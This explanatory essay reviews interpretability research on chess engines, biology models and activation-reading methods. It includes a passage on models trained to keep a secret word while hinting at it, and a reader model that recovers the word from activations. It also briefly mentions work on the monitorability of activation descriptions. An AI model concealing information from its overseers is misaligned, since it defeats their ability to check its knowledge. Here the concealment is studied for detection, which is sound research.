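In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. The figures below come from the 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

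The team began with two versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, 75 rating points apart, so the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves, because whatever explains the difference is something AlphaZero learned late in training.

In each position, AlphaZero's search looks at many continuations. The team compared the best continuation with one that AlphaZero rated clearly lower. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the better continuation, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same point of the worse one. The team then solved for a direction $v$:

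$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

The condition requires the better continuation to lie further along $v$ at every step up to the last, $T$. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights keeps most of them at zero, as in the penalty for AlphaZero's probes. The formula also needs a positive margin between the two sides, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it. Suppose there are only two activations, and the better continuation gives (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while the worse one gives (2, 1) and then (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) meets the condition because it puts the better continuation ahead at both steps. The direction (0, 1) fails because it gives a tie at the first step and puts the better continuation behind at the second.

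Some good plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those the team reversed the inequality. The team also added worse continuations that branch off one or more moves later, which rules out more of the directions that fit by accident.

Even so, a solution is little evidence by itself. One of the layers has 16,384 activations, and a single position provides far fewer comparisons, so some direction will nearly always fit. The evidence has to come from the team's next steps.

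### Two filters

The first filter keeps concepts that another network can learn. For each direction, the team looked for prototypes, which are other positions where it separates AlphaZero's chosen continuation from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest that agreed with the finished network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The team trained the student to imitate the finished network on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

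The students that trained on prototypes improved much more than those that trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set, they played the held-out prototypes as well as versions of AlphaZero that had needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. However, they also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit may come from prototypes being instructive in general and not from one shared idea. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

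The second filter is meant to remove concepts that people already know. The team ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions along which each set of activations varies. They then rebuilt each concept direction from the first $k$ directions of each set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

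This measure of novelty is rough because it compares the positions that occur in games, not what players understand. An idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to play could count as novel. Schut and colleagues chose their layers in a similar way. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and human games 7,857, which they take as a sign of concepts missing from human play. But the network learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it may just represent finer distinctions among the kinds of position most common in its training.

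### Four grandmasters

In the last test, four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, first solved puzzles made from the prototypes, four for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's continuations, with no verbal explanation or hint about which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

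| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

The fourth gain fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

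If study had no effect, all four players would still improve one time in 16, ignoring ties. Schut and colleagues also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error can't be that small, because thirteen whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight gains and two losses among them, have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be more than luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than they report.

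A larger difficulty is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. The student networks did, and some of their benefit did not come from any particular concept. A grandmaster who studies a dozen of AlphaZero's strangest plans may simply start to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think grandmasters are less susceptible to it because they look for such moves anyway. They could have separated this effect from learning the concept by having half of the players study puzzles from one concept and then solve puzzles from another.

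The puzzles were divided randomly between the two tests, so neither was easier by design, but with only four puzzles per concept, one hard position noticeably affects the result. Each player also had a different set of concepts, so the results can't distinguish a hard concept from a player who was slow to learn it. The authors call the study a proof of concept, which is about as much as four players can support. It makes it likely that very strong players can learn something from examples of AlphaZero's plans. It doesn't establish that any one of the 13 concepts is a single idea, or that the players learned it.

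### What AlphaZero added

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop further forward to attack a knight. If Black drives the bishop away with a pawn, it retreats to the square the grandmaster chose, but the pawn move has weakened Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

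Chess players are familiar with provoking weaknesses and with queen sacrifices. The grandmaster was surprised to see the two combined, with White giving up the queen for a long-term advantage and then calmly developing pieces. The grandmaster called a plan from another puzzle of the same concept useful but "not natural". The grandmaster's score rose from none of four puzzles right to two of four.

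Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They measured which directions tend to go together and found links between the concept and the familiar ideas of gaining space and recapturing pieces, though these links don't define it. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people more in when it applies ideas than in which ideas it has, since it puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If so, much of what it knows beyond human play may be a better sense of when a rule has an exception, which is hard to state and easier to learn from examples.

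### Two cases from biology

Biology has no puzzles with a known best move, so what a model has learned has to be checked against measurements. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained to predict DNA sequences from all branches of life. Researchers at Goodfire trained an SAE on it and found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, and for prophages, which are virus genomes lodged in the DNA of bacteria. Evo 2 learned these features without labels, but the researchers recognised them because biologists had already mapped such regions. The features are strong evidence about what Evo 2 represents but add little to biology, although such features can suggest missing annotations, as they did for proteins.

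In January 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente described a second case, involving Pleiades, a model that analyzes the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Pleiades can help distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and the researchers found that it relied heavily on fragment length. They then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths, without the model, and reported that it also worked on a separate group of patients.

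Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to look for tumours. The idea of using them for Alzheimer's came from studying the model. Any laboratory with blood samples can now repeat the test, so the finding no longer depends on whether the model's activations were read correctly.

The lengths could still be a shortcut. When blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. If clinics handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy people, fragment length would separate the groups for a reason unrelated to the disease. A second group of patients guards against this only if its samples don't share the same difference in handling.

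### Chess rules written as code

It may not be necessary to open the network at all. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, explain the moves of a chess engine from its evaluations alone. Their method, BinProp, needs no activations and no training. It builds a collection of motifs in a loop of 100 steps:

1. A language model writes a short program that returns "true" or "false" for a chess position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material".
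2. BinProp runs the program on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as better for the player to move and 100,000 that it rates as worse.
3. It keeps the motif if it is true more often in the better positions, by over one percentage point, and isn't largely a copy of a motif already in the collection.
4. The language model sees the result and tries again.

A material advantage, for example, appears in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones. To explain a move, BinProp compares the positions that follow from it with those that follow from a weaker move. It picks motifs that separate the two groups and also matter in general.

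Press and Golubev test each explanation on positions that the language model hasn't seen. Eight of these follow from the best move, eight follow from the weaker one, and eight start with the best move but include a later mistake that loses the advantage. They calculate its accuracy on each group and take the lowest of the three. The last group helps detect superficial explanations. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly but still be true after the mistake, when the advantage is gone.

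When Press and Golubev asked eight language models directly for motifs, the models' average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. All eight improved with BinProp, with averages from 17.4% to 29.6%. Claude Fable 5 went from the lowest score to the highest.

The paper doesn't discuss the fact that a program answering "true" or "false" at random for each position would average about 35%, more than the best result. This doesn't make the motifs worse than guessing, because positions that develop from the same game resemble each other. A real chess property, such as an extra pawn, tends to be true in nearly all of them or in none. A motif that tests for such a property then gets one whole group wrong and scores close to zero, which rarely happens with random answers. But the scores are useful only for comparing methods, and even then a method could score higher by proposing more erratic motifs.

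Two other tests don't have this problem. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and the evaluators built from higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish more often on which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66). They also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players, who preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the true figure could be 50%. Two players who judged the same question made the same choice only 63% of the time.

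Most of the 192 motifs are familiar chess ideas, such as extra material, dangerous passed pawns or a pair of bishops. Stockfish judged which side stood better, and the language models proposed ideas they had presumably learned from human writing about chess. A few motifs are less familiar. One, from Claude Opus 5, compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the piece that moves. Such a rule might be a useful idea that players lack or an awkward substitute for one they have, and BinProp does not test for novelty. Anyone can read the rule and try it, which is an advantage over AlphaZero's unnamed directions.

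Press and Golubev also tested an earlier method that does read activations. It uses probes for 21 concepts on Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on AlphaZero's design, and has a language model write a commentary from the five most relevant concepts. With Claude Fable 5 as the writer, the method scored 5.1%, compared with 29.6% for BinProp. This comparison does not isolate the effect of reading activations, because the earlier method's list of concepts was fixed in advance and its commentary had to be converted into code in an extra step. BinProp's explanations describe what distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not how Stockfish arrived at its evaluations.

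### Asking a second model to describe activations

A more direct way to put activations into words is to train one language model to read another's. In 2024 Alexander Pan and others proposed LatentQA, the task of answering ordinary questions about a model's activations. They had a language model write instructions, such as "talk like a pirate", along with questions and answers about the resulting behaviour. They ran the target model with these instructions and saved its activations, then trained a reader model to answer the questions from the activations. According to Barez and colleagues, this training helps because earlier methods put activations into a model that had not been trained to read them, so its inputs were unlike any it had seen.

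Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. Besides questions about instructions, their readers answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive, and guessed up to 20 words or word pieces that came just before or after the activations. The last task needs no labels, so any text will do. Each reader is a copy of the target model with some extra trained parameters. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and the researchers add one activation vector $v$ from the target to the reader's own activations $h$ at each placeholder:

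$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction scales $v$ to length 1, and multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ gives it the same length as $h$, the vector it is added to. Vectors from different layers therefore have a similar effect.

In one of the main tests, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The reader gave the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. The reader had not been trained on activations from models with secrets, and the secret words weren't in the prompts, so its right answers suggest that it read information the target had learned in training. In another test, the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the gap was smaller, 59% against 52%.

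*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) applies the same idea to models that generate images. Natural language autoencoders, another successor, work without a question. One model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The description is scored by how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original, so no labels are needed. Such methods seem well suited to a domain like cell biology, because a researcher could ask what a model has learned about a gene instead of sorting through thousands of features.

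### When the reader supplies the answer

A reader is also a language model with extensive knowledge. If it answers "dollar" when given activations from "the currency of the United States", the answer may come from the target's knowledge, or the reader may have recovered the question from the activations and answered it from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments designed to distinguish these explanations.

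The first experiment gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, but no activations, on six sets of facts from earlier studies. Llama 3.1 8B got 64% right, the same as the LatentQA reader, and a Mistral model got 68%, compared with the reader's 61%. A model can therefore do well on these tests without activations, although the tests had seemed to show that the method worked.

Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations, and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched the reader's performance on most of the six sets, so the activations hold enough of the input for a reader to answer questions by reconstructing the text.

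The third experiment used invented people. The team fine-tuned a target model on biographies that gave each person a country, a favourite food and other details, then gave the reader activations from the name. In one version, the facts fitted the stereotypes associated with the name. In another, the team shuffled the facts, and in a third it made up both the people and the facts.

| Biographies | Country: text only | Country: reader | Music: text only | Music: reader |
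|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts fit the names | 36% | 72% | 9% | 33% |
| Facts shuffled | 2% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Everything invented | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% is weak evidence that the reader recovered what the target had learned. When the target had learned shuffled facts that no longer matched the names, the reader's answers still fitted the original, stereotyped facts better.

Finally, the team trained the reader on invented biographies, so that it had knowledge the target lacked, and showed it activations from an ordinary Llama. A reader that reported only what the activations contained would have got nothing right, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the kind of fact. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since similar data from the same study had at most ten possible answers per question, but guesses don't come from the activations either.

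Karvonen and colleagues responded by building their own version of the shuffled test, since the original data weren't public. Their readers were trained only on the original models, before those models learned the biographies, so the readers couldn't have learned the facts in training. In the open models, the trained readers reached about 14% accuracy, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, accuracy reached 35%, though the extra training made no clear difference. Some of the right answers will be guesses, because "pizza" is a likely answer for anyone's favourite food. Testing the reader on activations from a model that never learned the biographies would show how many.

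The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because training on more varied data seems to let a reader pick up some, but not much, of the knowledge that only the target has. The open models answered more than 80% of direct questions about the same people, so asking them worked several times better than reading them. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their readers often guess wrongly and don't signal doubt, because they weren't trained to signal it.

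Later work treats the reader's limits as a separate problem. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what a reader can put into words, since a reader may be unable to describe a concept that is clearly in the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a description of activations can improve on reading the conversation only where the activations contain something that the input doesn't. It also acknowledges that its reader starts from the same base model as the target and shares its assumptions, and that it doesn't separate the two.

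Knowledge that people lack is the hardest case for a reader. A reader learns to describe activations from answers that people or other language models wrote, so its training has no examples of concepts without names. It may well describe such a concept with the nearest familiar word. The invented biographies showed a smaller version of this problem. The target had learned facts that were absent from the reader's training, and the reader got none of them right. A researcher could use a description as a first guess, then test it as Schut and colleagues tested their directions, or turn it into a measurement.

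### Whether people can follow

All of this assumes that people could understand the knowledge once extracted. Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, isn't sure. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from journalist Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. In the excerpt, Krenn says computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". He finds this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he doesn't think it is inevitable, since new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

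Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the AlphaZero study, now researches how to teach people at least part of what a network knows. She borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term "zone of proximal development", which means what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. This is why the study used grandmasters, who were already close enough to AlphaZero's ideas to learn them from examples.

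The excerpt raises two doubts about applying this to science. Science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and scientists have to explain their methods to each other. A grandmaster can win with a move that "is not natural" without explaining it, but a physicist who had only acquired a feel for the right answer would probably not be satisfied. Kim accepts that success is not guaranteed. She says she feels some urgency because she has young children, and wants them to be able to become experts in something and keep the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.
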